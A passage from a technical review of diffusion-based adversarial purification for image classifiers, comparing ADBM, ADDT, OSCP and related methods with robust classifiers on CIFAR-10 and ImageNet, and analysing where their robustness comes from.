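| DiffPure | 92.5 ± 0.5 | 42.2 ± 2.1 | 44.3 ± 1.3 | 60.8 ± 2.3 |
| ADBM | 91.9 ± 0.8 | 47.7 ± 2.2 | 49.6 ± 2.2 | 63.3 ± 1.9 |

If the runs are independent, the gains under $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_1$ are both about three times their standard error, so they are unlikely to be due to chance. The $\ell_2$ gain of 2.5 points is only about one and a half times its standard error and would be weak evidence alone. However, ADBM also scored higher than DiffPure under three other $\ell_2$ attacks: 66.8% against 63.9% under AutoAttack, 78.3% against 74.8% under Carlini–Wagner, and 84.8% against 78.3% under DeepFool. ADBM also did better on SVHN, by 5.2 points on average and by 2.4 points under $\ell_2$.

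ADBM's clean accuracy hardly changed, so its gain, unlike part of AToP's, doesn't come from restoring accuracy on ordinary images. The gain is as large against $\ell_1$ attacks as against $\ell_\infty$ attacks, so it isn't limited to the threat used in training. This may be because the training attack has to survive heavy noise, which leaves fewer details specific to the bound. The gain is still modest, and at 8/255 ADBM trails the robust classifiers in the same paper by more than 16 points.

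With a single reverse step, ADBM averages 52.8% over the three threats, compared with 49.3% for DiffPure. Purifying and classifying a CIFAR-10 image then takes 0.06 seconds on an Nvidia 3090. At 8/255, ADBM's lead shrinks to 2.7 points, which is within random variation.

ADBM also tests whether a purifier trained against one classifier helps another. It places a purifier trained against the WideResNet-70-16 in front of two other classifiers, and compares it with DiffPure and with purifiers trained directly for those classifiers. The figures are again percentages averaged over the three threats.

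| Classifier | DiffPure | ADBM trained on another classifier | ADBM trained on this one |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10 | 48.8 | 52.9 | 53.1 |
| Vision transformer | 39.5 | 43.2 | 45.1 |

Nearly all the gain carried over to the smaller WideResNet and about two thirds of it to the transformer, whose architecture is very different. The developers suggest the gain carried over because attacks also transfer between classifiers. A provider could therefore fine-tune one purifier and use it with several classifiers, though it would lose some robustness on those least like the original classifier.

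### A small training loss doesn't bound the worst attack

ADBM's Theorem 1 gives a bound for purification in one reverse step without added noise. If $L_b \le \delta$, then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat{x}_0 - x_0\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{(1-\alpha_T)\,T}{\alpha_T}\;\delta$$

where $\delta$ is now a number that limits the loss, and $T$ counts time steps. The proof is simple. The purified picture differs from the clean one by $\sigma_T$ times the network's prediction error at time $T$. The training loss is an average over $T$ time steps, so the error at any one step can be up to $T$ times that average. Nie and colleagues' bound for DiffPure always includes the length of the attack and can't reach zero. ADBM's bound reaches zero if the training loss does, and its developers call this a stronger guarantee.

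But the loss in the theorem is for the attack that the system actually faces. For a guarantee against every attack, one would need

$$\max_{\epsilon_a \in \mathcal{S}} L_b(x_0, \epsilon_a) \le \delta$$

for each test image. Training gives evidence about something much weaker, the average loss on training images under attacks found in three PGD steps. An average loss of 1 over a thousand cases is compatible with a loss of 1,000 on one of them and 0 on the rest. An attacker who chooses $\epsilon_a$ after training will look for that one case. The attacker also works against the finished network, while the training attacks targeted earlier versions of it.

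The bound also requires an unrealistically small loss. With 100 time steps, its constant is about 11.6. On the model's scale from −1 to 1, a full 8/255 attack on CIFAR-10 has a squared length of about 12.1. The loss must therefore stay below about 1.05 to guarantee that the purified picture is closer to the original than the attacked one was. That is less than 0.04% of the expected squared length of the noise in the target, which is 3,072. Some of the noise is indistinguishable from the fine texture of a picture, so the loss can't fall to zero even without an attack. Even if the purified picture were very close to the original, it wouldn't be guaranteed the right label, since standard classifiers fail on small changes.

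A second theorem states that, with infinitely many time steps, ADBM is more likely than DiffPure to recover a non-adversarial image. The proof drops the normalizing constants of two different probability distributions and subtracts one result from the other, so the inequality doesn't follow as written, and the evidence for ADBM comes from the attack results.

### ADDT disguises the attack as noise

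ADDT comes from *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*, which argues that diffusion purifiers owe most of their robustness to randomness and are weak at actually removing attacks. ADDT is its attempt to strengthen the removal. Where ADBM changes the path of the reverse process, ADDT keeps the ordinary path and replaces a small part of the noise with an attack:

$$x'_t = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\left(\sqrt{1-\lambda_t^2}\;\epsilon + \lambda_t\, m(\delta)\right)$$

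Here $\delta$ is again a perturbation, $m$ makes it look like Gaussian noise, and $\lambda_t$ sets how much of it goes into the noise. The network learns to recover $x_0$ as in ordinary denoising, except that part of the noise is adversarial. In the experiments, $\lambda_t$ is $0.03\sqrt{\alpha_t/(1-\alpha_t)}$, capped at 0.3. At DiffPure's stopping time, $\lambda_t$ is about 0.09, so the adversarial part makes up less than 1% of the noise variance.

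The mapping is there because diffusion models expect Gaussian noise. It draws one Gaussian number for each pixel value and rearranges these numbers so that they have the same rank order as the perturbation. With five invented values:

| Perturbation $\delta$ | Rank | Gaussian draw | Mapped value $m(\delta)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 4 | 0.15 | 0.62 |
| −2.0 | 1 | 1.07 | −1.31 |
| 0.1 | 3 | −0.48 | 0.15 |
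| 3.5 | 5 | 0.62 | 1.07 |
| −0.3 | 2 | −1.31 | −0.48 |

The mapping replaces the largest perturbation, 3.5, with the largest draw, 1.07, and so on down to the smallest. This preserves the order but discards the sizes, so 3.5 no longer stands out. It can also reverse signs, so if the perturbation brightened every pixel, the mapped version would darken about half of them.

To find $\delta$, ADDT starts from a small random perturbation and runs five rounds. In each round it maps $\delta$, estimates the clean image in one call, and computes the gradient of a frozen classifier's loss with respect to the mapped values. Because sorting blocks the gradient, ADDT adds this gradient to $\delta$ directly. ADDT also draws new noise in each round, a choice that hurt ADBM in the ablation. This may affect ADDT less because accumulating gradients averages out some of the randomness, whereas each of ADBM's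 steps is as large as the whole bound.

The next table shows percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 before and after ADDT, with a WideResNet-28-10 and an $\ell_\infty$ bound of 8/255. The developers tested the first 1,024 images, using full gradients. The DDPM purifier adds noise in the reverse process, while the DDIM purifier doesn't. DiffPure here uses a larger network than either. EDM is a newer type of diffusion model.

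| Purifier | Clean | PGD, 20 steps, 10 EOT samples | PGD, 200 steps, 20 EOT samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDPM | 85.94 → 85.64 | 47.27 → 51.46 | 41.02 → 46.19 |
| DDIM | 88.96 → 88.18 | 43.16 → 47.85 | 36.23 → 41.11 |
| DiffPure | 89.26 → 89.94 | 55.96 → 62.11 | 48.93 → 55.76 |
| EDM | 86.43 → 86.33 | 62.50 → 66.41 | – |

The longer attack lowers every score by five to seven points, but the gains from training remain. Against perturbations of $\ell_2$ norm 0.5, ADDT was tested only with the shorter attack, and the gains are between 0.8 and 3 points.

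ADDT's gains are smaller under AutoAttack. The ADDT paper reports a fault in AutoAttack's version for randomized defenses, which counts an image as successfully attacked after one misclassification, even if the defense would usually classify it correctly. When the code was changed to test each candidate 20 times, DiffPure's accuracy fell from 62.11% to 56.25%, in line with its accuracy under the shorter PGD attack. This fault may explain some of AutoAttack's weakness against purifiers in earlier tests. Under the corrected version, ADDT raised DiffPure's accuracy by only 2 points, to 58.20%, and DDPM's by 1.8. The 200-step PGD attack is stronger against DiffPure both with and without ADDT, so the 6.8-point gain under that attack is the better estimate, but the gain clearly depends on the attack.

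ADDT also includes a control that is missing from ADBM's main experiments. Fine-tuning DDPM on clean images left robust accuracy unchanged at 47.27%. Fine-tuning on perturbations chosen to spoil the reconstruction, without a classifier, gave 46.97%. Neither extra training nor training on difficult noise in general therefore explains the gain. As with ADBM, the benefit appeared only when a classifier's errors guided the attack.

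But the purifier also works with classifiers it wasn't trained with. After training with the WideResNet-28-10, the DDPM version scored 51.46% with that classifier, 52.54% with the larger WideResNet-70-16 and 48.63% with a vision transformer, all at the shorter attack setting.

The evidence for the Gaussian mapping is mixed. In the ADDT paper's CIFAR-10 experiments, versions trained without it, using ordinary $\ell_\infty$ perturbations from five PGD steps, were more robust to $\ell_\infty$ attacks and slightly less robust to $\ell_2$ attacks.

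| Purifier | Threat | No fine-tuning | With mapping | Without mapping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPM | $\ell_\infty$ | 47.27 | 51.46 | 52.64 |
| DDPM | $\ell_2$ | 69.34 | 70.12 | 68.55 |
| DDIM | $\ell_\infty$ | 42.19 | 46.48 | 50.49 |
| DDIM | $\ell_2$ | 70.02 | 71.19 | 70.31 |

The developers conclude that the mapping helps the training generalize, but the $\ell_2$ differences are about 1 to 1.6 points on 1,024 images, and for DDIM the mapping does 4 points worse against the seen threat. The mapping has a clearer benefit for image quality, though this may not matter to a defender who only wants correct labels. The Fréchet inception distance, which measures how much generated images differ from real ones, rose from 3.2 to 5.2 after training with the mapping and to 13.6 without it.

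ADDT barely improved robustness on the full ImageNet dataset. At 4/255, it raised accuracy under the 200-step attack from 35.31% to 35.83%, a gain of about five images out of 1,024. The developers suggest that larger models and more data may be necessary, as they are for adversarial training of classifiers. Their ImageNet diffusion model had only 12 epochs of training before 8 epochs of fine-tuning.

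### More noise buys a similar gain

A defender can also make DiffPure more robust by adding more noise, without any training. *ADBM* tests this on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with the same five reverse steps as in its main comparison. All figures are percentages.

| Purifier | Noising steps | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 100 | 92.38 | 42.16 |
| DiffPure | 130 | 89.84 | 47.85 |
| DiffPure | 150 | 87.89 | 49.02 |
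| ADBM | 100 | 91.9 | 47.7 |

With 30 more noising steps, DiffPure matches ADBM's robust accuracy but loses about two more points of clean accuracy. So fine-tuning here improves the trade-off between robust and clean accuracy, but by less than it appears to when both methods are compared at one noise level. ADBM could also use more noise, since its training covered stopping times from 100 to 200 steps.

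The ADDT results contain a similar pair, the EDM purifier before fine-tuning and DiffPure after it. EDM adds about one and a half times as much noise as DiffPure, relative to the image. The two score about the same under the shorter attack (62.50% for EDM and 62.11% for DiffPure), but EDM has lower clean accuracy (86.43% against 89.94%). The models differ in other ways too, so noise may not account for the whole difference. Fine-tuning with ADDT raised EDM's score under attack to 66.41%, so it still helped at the higher noise level.

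*NADD* adds extra noise both to the input and during the reverse process, and applies a correction intended to keep the result close to the original picture. Comparing *NADD*, ADBM and ADDT at varying noise levels and equal clean accuracy would show whether fine-tuning or better handling of heavy noise helps more.

### One-step purifiers trained on attacks

ADBM can run in one reverse step, but its developers didn't train it specifically for that. Lei, Yam and colleagues (2024), in *Instant Adversarial Purification with Adversarial Consistency Distillation*, did build a purifier for a single step, called OSCP. It starts from Stable Diffusion, a public image generator that works on a compressed code $z$ of the picture. Lei and colleagues distill this model into a consistency model, which jumps from a noised code to a clean one in one call. A consistency model learns to give the same answer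 from neighboring points on a reverse path. Their version trains on codes that also contain an attack:

$$z_t^* = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\,z + \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,(\epsilon + \delta_{\text{adv}})$$

Ten PGD steps against a ResNet-50 produce $\delta_{\text{adv}}$. In the training formula, the attack grows with the noise. At test time, the attack is already in the image before noising, and both shrink by a factor of $\sqrt{\alpha_t}$, so the training path doesn't match the codes the purifier receives in use. *DBLP*, the faster purifier from 2025, corrects this by using ADBM's $k_t$ in the compressed code, which gives the attack its proper weight at the noisiest point.

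OSCP purifies an ImageNet image in about 0.1 seconds, compared with about 11 seconds for DiffPure on the same hardware. Lei and colleagues report 74.19% robust accuracy for OSCP under AutoAttack at 4/255, close to its clean accuracy of 77.63%. Their table also lists DiffPure at 73.02% under AutoAttack, but Lee and Kim measured 38.71% for DiffPure with an attack through the purifier. The AutoAttack evaluations in Lei and colleagues' table apparently targeted the classifier alone, so those results don't measure robustness to an adaptive attacker.

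Lei and colleagues also ran Diff-PGD, an attack designed for diffusion defenses, with ten steps at 8/255. With a ResNet-50, OSCP kept 59.0% accuracy and DiffPure 53.8%. With a vision transformer, OSCP kept 34.1% and DiffPure 16.6%. OSCP used a stopping time of 250 and DiffPure used 100, so some of OSCP's lead may come from heavier noise. They skipped EOT because the network is deterministic, but the purifier draws random noise before calling it. They also fixed the random seed in every experiment, so the results don't show how the system would do with fresh noise.

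OSCP and DBLP also give the network an edge map of the attacked image to preserve its outlines, so the attacker can also influence the result through the edge map. Standard edge detection uses hard thresholds and passes on no useful gradient, so a gradient attack will miss this route unless it uses BPDA for the edge-detection step.

Lei and colleagues ran an ablation to separate the effect of adversarial training from that of the edge maps. The figures are percentages on 500 ImageNet images under 100-step PGD at 4/255, which apparently again targets only the classifier.

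| Edge maps | Trained on attacks | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 75.0 | 72.4 |
| No | Yes | 74.0 | 72.6 |
| Yes | No | 77.0 | 73.2 |
| Yes | Yes | 76.8 | 75.0 |

Fine-tuning the purifier on attacks raised the number of correctly classified images by one without the edge maps and by nine with them. The test left little room for a large benefit, because the attack lowered accuracy by only 2.6 points even without this fine-tuning.

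*DBLP* reports much higher figures for CIFAR-10, with 58.4% at 8/255 compared with 47.7% for ADBM and 42.2% for DiffPure. Its average over $\ell_\infty$, $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ attacks is 60.73%, although its 59.4% under $\ell_2$ is lower than the figures for both ADBM and DiffPure. It copies the ADBM and DiffPure figures from ADBM's 200-step test, and its main text doesn't give the number of attack steps or EOT samples used for *DBLP*, so the test conditions may differ.

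The ImageNet results are another reason for caution. With a ResNet-50 at 8/255, *DBLP* kept 74.2% accuracy under 200-step PGD but 63.0% under ten-step Diff-PGD. The shorter attack lowered accuracy far more, so the longer one probably didn't take the purifier into account. Under Diff-PGD, *DBLP* scored 4 points higher than OSCP with the same classifier. The published ablation of *DBLP*'s main components varies only the edge maps, so it isn't clear how much ADBM's path contributes.

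*CoDefend* (2025) applies the same idea to models that answer questions about images. It fine-tunes InstructPix2Pix, an image-editing diffusion model, on attacked images. The correlation with the true attack pattern was 0.82 for the fine-tuned model and 0.71 for the original. This is evidence that fine-tuning helps a model recognize attacks like those it trained on, but an adaptive attacker would look for different attacks.

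### The gains side by side

Each diffusion model is best compared with itself before training on attacks, because the baselines differ so much. ADDT reaches 55.76% and ADBM 47.7%, but ADDT's DiffPure already scored 6.7 points higher before any fine-tuning, with a different sampler and classifier. The first five rows below use PGD with full gradients, 200 steps and 20 EOT samples. The last row is OSCP's ablation with edge maps, under the weaker attack. All figures are robust accuracies in percent.

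| Method | Test | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADBM | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 42.2 | 47.7 | 5.5 |
| ADDT on DDPM | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 41.0 | 46.2 | 5.2 |
| ADDT on DiffPure | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 48.9 | 55.8 | 6.8 |
| ADBM | ImageNet-100, 4/255 | 22.2 | 25.2 | 3.0 |
| ADDT | ImageNet, 4/255 | 35.3 | 35.8 | 0.5 |
| OSCP | ImageNet, 4/255 | 73.2 | 75.0 | 1.8 |

ADBM and ADDT treat the attack quite differently in training, but both gain 5 to 7 points on CIFAR-10. Two groups found a similar effect using separate code, which makes it more credible than either result alone. AGDM's guide gained 17 points, but under the weaker surrogate attack.

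The smaller gains on larger images are a problem for the approach, since ImageNet is where purification comes closest to robust classifiers. ADBM's 3-point gain is on a 100-class subset, where its $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ gains are about the same size. None of these tests uses a robust classifier behind the fine-tuned purifier. ADBM and ADDT both fine-tune the purifier using the errors of standard classifiers. A robust classifier makes different errors, so combining the two would probably require fine-tuning the purifier again with the robust classifier in place.

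## Which part supplies the robustness

A combined defense's robust accuracy doesn't show where the robustness comes from. The classifier may have learned to tolerate perturbations, the purifier may remove them, or the purifier's randomness may keep the attacker from finding one that works. If the robustness comes from randomness, the defender loses it when the attacker can predict the random numbers.

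### Seen and unseen threats

*ADBM* compares the two defenses separately under three bounds on CIFAR-10. The best robust classifier it tests is from Zekai Wang and coauthors (2023), who trained it on about 50 million images generated by a diffusion model. All the robust classifiers were trained only on $\ell_\infty$ attacks. *ADBM* tests them with AutoAttack, and tests DiffPure with the paper's own 200-step PGD attack. All figures are percentages.

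| Defense | Clean | $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | $\ell_1$, 12 | $\ell_2$, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust classifier, Rebuffi and coauthors | 88.54 | 64.26 | 12.06 | 32.29 |
| Robust classifier, Zekai Wang and coauthors | 93.25 | 70.72 | 8.48 | 28.98 |
| DiffPure, standard classifier | 92.5 | 42.2 | 44.3 | 60.8 |

The 2023 classifier beats DiffPure by 28.5 points under $\ell_\infty$, the threat it was trained against, but trails it by 36 points under $\ell_1$ and 32 under $\ell_2$. Compared with the older classifier, it is 6.5 points more robust under $\ell_\infty$ but more than three points less robust under each of the other bounds.

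The $\ell_1$ result makes sense because an $\ell_1$ attacker can concentrate its change in a few values. For example, it can move 48 values by a quarter of the brightness range each, while the classifier's training never included a value that moved by more than 8 steps out of 255. The attacker's total change is still smaller than training allowed, since a perturbation that uses the full 8/255 on all 3,072 values has an $\ell_1$ length of about 96, eight times the $\ell_1$ bound.

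These figures suggest that in a combination, adversarial training would supply most of the robustness to $\ell_\infty$ attacks at 8/255, and the purifier would mainly need to avoid doing harm. Under $\ell_1$ attacks, the roles would be reversed. Always choosing whichever defense was right would give at most 52.8% accuracy there, the sum of the two accuracies, so the robust classifier could add at most 8.5 points to DiffPure's score. Running the purifier before the robust classifier might do better than this if the purifier spread or shrank a concentrated perturbation enough for the classifier to tolerate it.

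All this is inferred from separate systems. Until somebody attacks the combination under all three bounds, it could have the strengths of both parts or the weaknesses of both.

### When the attacker knows the random draws

*Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* measures what randomness contributes by giving the attacker the random numbers that the purifier will use. A real attacker could have them if the system's random seed leaked. The test used a DDPM purifier with a standard WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

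| Random draws the attacker knows | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 47.27 |
| Noise added at the start | 45.41 |
| Noise added in the reverse process | 35.25 |
| Both | 16.80 |

Keeping either the starting noise or the reverse noise hidden from the attacker preserves most of the accuracy. Revealing only the starting noise lowers accuracy by 2 points, revealing only the reverse noise lowers it by 12, and revealing both lowers it by 30. A DDIM purifier, whose only randomness is the starting noise, lost almost all its robustness once the attacker knew that noise.

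According to the paper, diffusion purifiers mostly evade the best attack direction instead of removing the attack. Its loss plots for 128 images support this. The loss rises steeply along the direction found by an attacker who knows the random draws, but only moderately along the direction EOT finds. A robust classifier's loss, by contrast, tends to be fairly flat in every direction.

But a drop from 47.27% to 16.80% doesn't mean that the missing 30 points were an illusion. Let $c(\delta,\xi)$ be 1 if the system classifies the attacked image correctly with random draws $\xi$, and 0 otherwise. For any image,

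$$\mathbb{E}_{\xi}\Big[\min_{\delta\in\mathcal S} c(\delta,\xi)\Big]\;\le\;\min_{\delta\in\mathcal S}\,\mathbb{E}_{\xi}\big[c(\delta,\xi)\big]\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_{\xi}\big[c(\delta_{\text{EOT}},\xi)\big]$$

The left side is the accuracy when the attacker chooses a perturbation after seeing the draws. The middle is the accuracy under the best single perturbation chosen before the draws, which is the true robust accuracy when the draws are hidden. The right side is the accuracy under the perturbation that an EOT attack actually finds. The gap between left and middle is real protection against anyone who can't predict the draws, and the gap between middle and right is due to the attack's failure to find the best perturbation. The known-draw test puts the left side at 16.80% or lower, and the longer attack in the same paper lowers the right side to 41.02%, so the middle could be anywhere between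 the two sides.

The ADDT paper has one experiment on the middle term. The attacker knew 128 possible sets of draws and averaged the attack direction over all of them. This perturbation raised the loss much less than one made for a single known set, which suggests that no single direction works well for every draw. However, the attack took only one step, and a longer search might have found a perturbation that worked better across the draws.

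Another experiment added randomness to DiffPure's reverse process through an extra noisy correction. The table shows robust accuracy in percent under 20-step PGD with 10 EOT samples, with and without the paper's adversarial fine-tuning of the diffusion model.

| | Original diffusion model | Fine-tuned on attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Usual reverse process | 55.96 | 62.11 |
| Extra randomness | 59.77 | 65.23 |

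Extra randomness alone raised robust accuracy by 3.8 points, fine-tuning alone by 6.2, and the two together by 9.3. The gains almost add up, so they probably have different causes. Fine-tuning also raised accuracy when the attacker knew the random draws, so it must have improved how the purifier handles the attack. Part of the gain from extra randomness may have come from ten EOT samples being too few for the attack. The extra randomness also lowered clean accuracy by four points and didn't help against $\ell_2$ attacks.

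### How much of the attack survives purification

*Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* reports that purification moves attacked images farther from the clean originals, contrary to what one might expect. For CIFAR-10 images attacked at 8/255, the Euclidean distance to the originals grew from 1.08 to 3.64 after purification with DDPM and to 2.81 with DDIM. A measure of visual similarity also got worse, and the distance increased for other attacks, for random perturbations and on ImageNet.

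This is consistent with dividing the purified image's error into two parts, the change the purifier itself makes and what is left of the attack. The researchers measured the two separately. When they purified one clean image repeatedly with different random draws, the results lay on average 3.28 from their center. When they held the draws fixed and purified slightly different copies of the image, the copies' average distance from their center shrank from 1.00 to 0.24. So the purifier makes a large change of its own, mostly determined by its random draws, but it also shrinks the differences between nearby inputs to about a quarter of their original size.

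The paper calls this shrinkage the compression rate:

$$\text{CR} = \frac{\|g_\xi(x+\eta) - g_\xi(x)\|}{\|\eta\|}$$

where $g_\xi$ is the purifier with fixed draws and $\eta$ is a small random perturbation. A lower rate means more compression. The next table gives the average rate for two samplers at different amounts of noising, followed by robust accuracy under PGD when the attacker knows the draws.

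| Noising steps | DDPM, rate | DDPM, robust (%) | DDIM, rate | DDIM, robust (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.552 | 0.1 | 0.641 | 0.1 |
| 50 | 0.299 | 8.6 | 0.364 | 2.2 |
| 100 | 0.231 | 23.7 | 0.281 | 10.9 |
| 150 | 0.201 | 35.3 | 0.241 | 15.6 |

Robustness rises steeply once the compression rate falls below about 0.3. The curve has this shape because each image has a smallest perturbation that fools the classifier, and an attack fails if compression shrinks it below that size. From these thresholds and the compression rate alone, the paper predicts robustness of 26.0% for DDPM and 10.6% for DDIM at 100 steps, close to the measured values. The table also shows that heavier noising improves robustness even when the attacker knows every random draw, so hiding the gradient can't be its only effect.

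Purification doesn't compress every change equally, and a simple model shows why. Suppose natural images follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, and the purifier moves an image toward more probable ones in small steps of size $h$:

$$x \leftarrow x - h\,\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)$$

Along a direction in which images have variance $\sigma_i^2$, each step multiplies the perturbation by $1 - h/\sigma_i^2$. With $h = 0.01$, one step halves the perturbation along a direction with variance 0.02 but shrinks it by only 1% along a direction with variance 1. So changes that make the picture look unnatural disappear quickly, while those that turn one plausible picture into another survive. The paper reports the same pattern in real diffusion models.

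Its main comparison somewhat overstates the role of randomness. Fixing the draws lowered DDPM's robust accuracy from 71.9% to 23.7%, but the 71.9% was measured using PGD without EOT. With EOT, accuracy with hidden draws was 59.3%, so 40% of the robustness remained once the attacker knew the draws. The corresponding share in the ADDT paper's test is 36%. On ImageNet, accuracy fell from 63.7% to 29.5% at 4/255, but that test used BPDA, so even 29.5% may be too high.

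### Where the explanations agree and conflict

The ADDT and compression papers both report that hidden draws account for more than half of the measured robustness, and that some robustness remains without them. This contradicts Lucas and colleagues' conclusion that most of DiffPure's robustness comes from denoising.

One paper reports that the purifier is weak at removing attacks and the other reports that it compresses them substantially, but their numbers are compatible. If compression worked equally in all directions, an attack of 8 brightness steps would shrink by about three quarters, to about 2 steps, which is still enough to fool a standard classifier on most images.

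The harder disagreement is about whether randomness counts as a real defense. The compression paper counts robustness as genuine only if it holds when the attacker knows the random draws, and it calls the rest gradient masking. It argues that EOT is effectively a transfer attack, because EOT finds a perturbation that works on average, which is then tested against one particular set of draws. The correlation between EOT's perturbations and those made with known draws was only 0.17. The ADDT paper holds that randomness can be a real defense. The inequality above supports the ADDT paper on what counts as genuine robustness, since an attacker who can't predict the draws faces a harder problem. But it also allows for a large attack failure, and neither paper measured the size of that failure.

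Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, offer a third description, in which purifiers mostly weaken or redirect perturbations and rarely reverse them. To map these effects, they purified an ImageNet picture ten times and averaged the results, then did the same for five copies with random changes of 16 brightness steps. They marked a location as "purified" if none of the five averages differed from the original average by more than 2 steps. They marked it as "smooth" if all five differed by more than 2 steps in the same direction, even though the changes to the input had different signs. Smooth locations were more common than purified ones.

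This is consistent with a purifier that moves nearby images to a common place away from the original. But the maps are weak evidence about DiffPure. All five comparisons use the same baseline average, so a chance error in that average shifts all five in the same direction. In the compression paper's CIFAR-10 test, a single purified image varied by about 15 brightness steps per value from run to run. Averaging ten runs would reduce that to nearly 5, still more than the 2-step threshold. If the variation on ImageNet is similar, some of the smooth locations are artifacts. The maps also use random changes instead of attacks.

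The attack results in the same paper are more informative. Wang and colleagues computed perturbations of at most 4/255 through a DDIM purifier with three reverse steps, then tested them on other purifiers placed before the same standard ResNet-50. They used only images that every system had classified correctly before the attack. With DiffPure as the purifier, the perturbations made the classifier misclassify 63.6% of these images, compared with 6.0% for perturbations computed against the classifier alone. The attack used neither DiffPure's random draws nor its full reverse process. So purifiers with different draws and samplers share many weaknesses, and hiding the draws protects less than a comparison between single random seeds would suggest.

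### The same diffusion model at training time

Instead of running a diffusion model on every input, a defender can use it to help train the robust classifier, which then runs alone. Zekai Wang and coauthors use a diffusion model to generate extra training images, then run ordinary adversarial training on them. This counteracts robust overfitting, a common problem in which robustness on test images falls during training even though the training loss keeps improving.

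Synthetic images come with large gains in robust accuracy. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) lists 55.27% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for a WideResNet-34-10 trained without them. A smaller WideResNet-28-10 reaches 63.35% with one million synthetic images and 67.31% with 20 million. The runs with more images also trained for longer, so the images don't explain the whole difference. Still, the difference is larger than the 5 to 7 points gained by fine-tuning a diffusion purifier on attacks.

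Huang and colleagues add another use of the diffusion model. While it removes noise, its network computes internal features of the picture, and they train the classifier to match these features even when its own input has been attacked. The training loss becomes

$$L = L_{\text{AT}} - \lambda\,\cos\big(p(h(x+\delta)),\, d(x_t)\big)$$

Here $L_{\text{AT}}$ is the adversarial training loss, $h(x+\delta)$ is the classifier's features for the attacked image, and $d(x_t)$ is the frozen diffusion model's features for a noised copy of the clean image. The small network $p$ maps one set of features to the other, and $\lambda$, set to 1.2, is the weight on the feature-matching term. After training, the developers discard both $p$ and the diffusion model.

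The table shows percent accuracy before and after adding this alignment, with robust accuracy measured by AutoAttack. The attack bounds are $\ell_\infty = 8/255$ and $\ell_2 = 0.5$ on CIFAR-10, and $\ell_\infty = 4/255$ and $\ell_2 = 2.0$ on ImageNet. The classifiers were trained only on $\ell_\infty$ attacks.

| Classifier | Synthetic images | Clean | $\ell_\infty$ | $\ell_2$ (unseen) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
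| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-34-10 | None | 84.62 → 89.18 | 55.27 → 57.71 | 62.28 → 66.10 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | 20 million | 92.44 → 93.17 | 67.31 → 67.86 | 70.25 → 71.77 |
| CIFAR-10, vision transformer | 50 million | 94.35 → 95.13 | 71.31 → 72.03 | 72.00 → 73.68 |
| ImageNet, ConvNeXt-B | None | 71.91 → 74.53 | 49.40 → 51.77 | 40.01 → 44.65 |
| ImageNet, ConvNeXt-B | 4 million | 74.40 → 76.30 | 54.34 → 56.42 | 43.54 → 47.64 |

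Alignment improves every result, though with many synthetic images the $\ell_\infty$ gain on CIFAR-10 is less than a point. The two ImageNet rows give a complete two-by-two comparison, which is missing for purifiers. Under $\ell_\infty$, synthetic images alone add 4.9 points, alignment alone adds 2.4, and together they add 7.0, so the gains from two ways of using diffusion models in training can be almost fully additive.

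A control experiment suggests that the diffusion model helps because learning to generate images produces features that learning to classify noisy ones doesn't. Huang and colleagues trained a network of the same type to classify noisy images, then aligned the classifier with its features instead of the diffusion model's. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with one million synthetic images fell from 64.09% to 62.62%, below the 63.35% reached without alignment.

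The $\ell_2$ column doesn't show that adversarial training has caught up with purifiers on unseen threats, because its CIFAR-10 bound is half of ADBM's. Zekai Wang and coauthors' classifier keeps 69.78% accuracy at an $\ell_2$ bound of 0.5 but only 28.98% at 1, where DiffPure keeps 60.8%. Huang and colleagues' main results include neither the larger bound nor $\ell_1$ attacks, so it isn't clear how much alignment would help against either.

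### What a purifier would have to add at test time

These training methods change the standard a combination has to meet. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, a classifier that uses no diffusion model at test time keeps about 72% accuracy. Adding a purifier in front of it has to raise that figure under a strong attack on the whole system, or offer something else the classifier lacks. On ImageNet at 4/255, the classifier alone reaches 56.42%, compared with the 38.71% that Lee and Kim measured for DiffPure. The newer classifier started from a much stronger pretrained network, which might also improve a purifier's score, so the gap isn't a fair comparison of the two defenses.

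The compression results give some reason for optimism. At DDPM's average rate of 0.231, an attack of size 8/255 would shrink to 1.85/255. Zekai Wang and coauthors' classifier keeps 89.71% accuracy at 2/255, so the prediction method that worked for standard classifiers would predict accuracy near 90% for the combination, even against an attacker who knew the random draws.

That prediction is probably far too high. The average rate describes random perturbations, which lie mostly in directions that the purifier compresses well. Standard classifiers are vulnerable in many of those directions too, which may be why the method worked for them. Robust classifiers' remaining weaknesses appear to be different. Wang and colleagues' sensitivity maps for these classifiers concentrate on the meaningful parts of the picture. Changes there are more likely to produce another plausible image, and purification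 preserves such changes. If so, the purifier removes mainly perturbations that the robust classifier already handles correctly and leaves those that still cause errors. This would also fit Croce and colleagues' finding that several other purifiers helped weak classifiers but not robust ones.

An experiment could identify the source of the robustness by attacking the classifier alone, then with the purifier in front of it, first when the attacker knows the purifier's random draws and then when they are hidden. If the combination is more robust than the classifier alone even when the draws are known, the purifier removes perturbations that adversarial training missed. If it is more robust only when the draws are hidden, the gain comes from randomness, and the defender has to keep the draws unpredictable and limit repeated attempts. Repeating the three measurements under $\ell_1$ and larger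 $\ell_2$ bounds would show whether the purifier still protects against a range of attack types when paired with the robust classifier.

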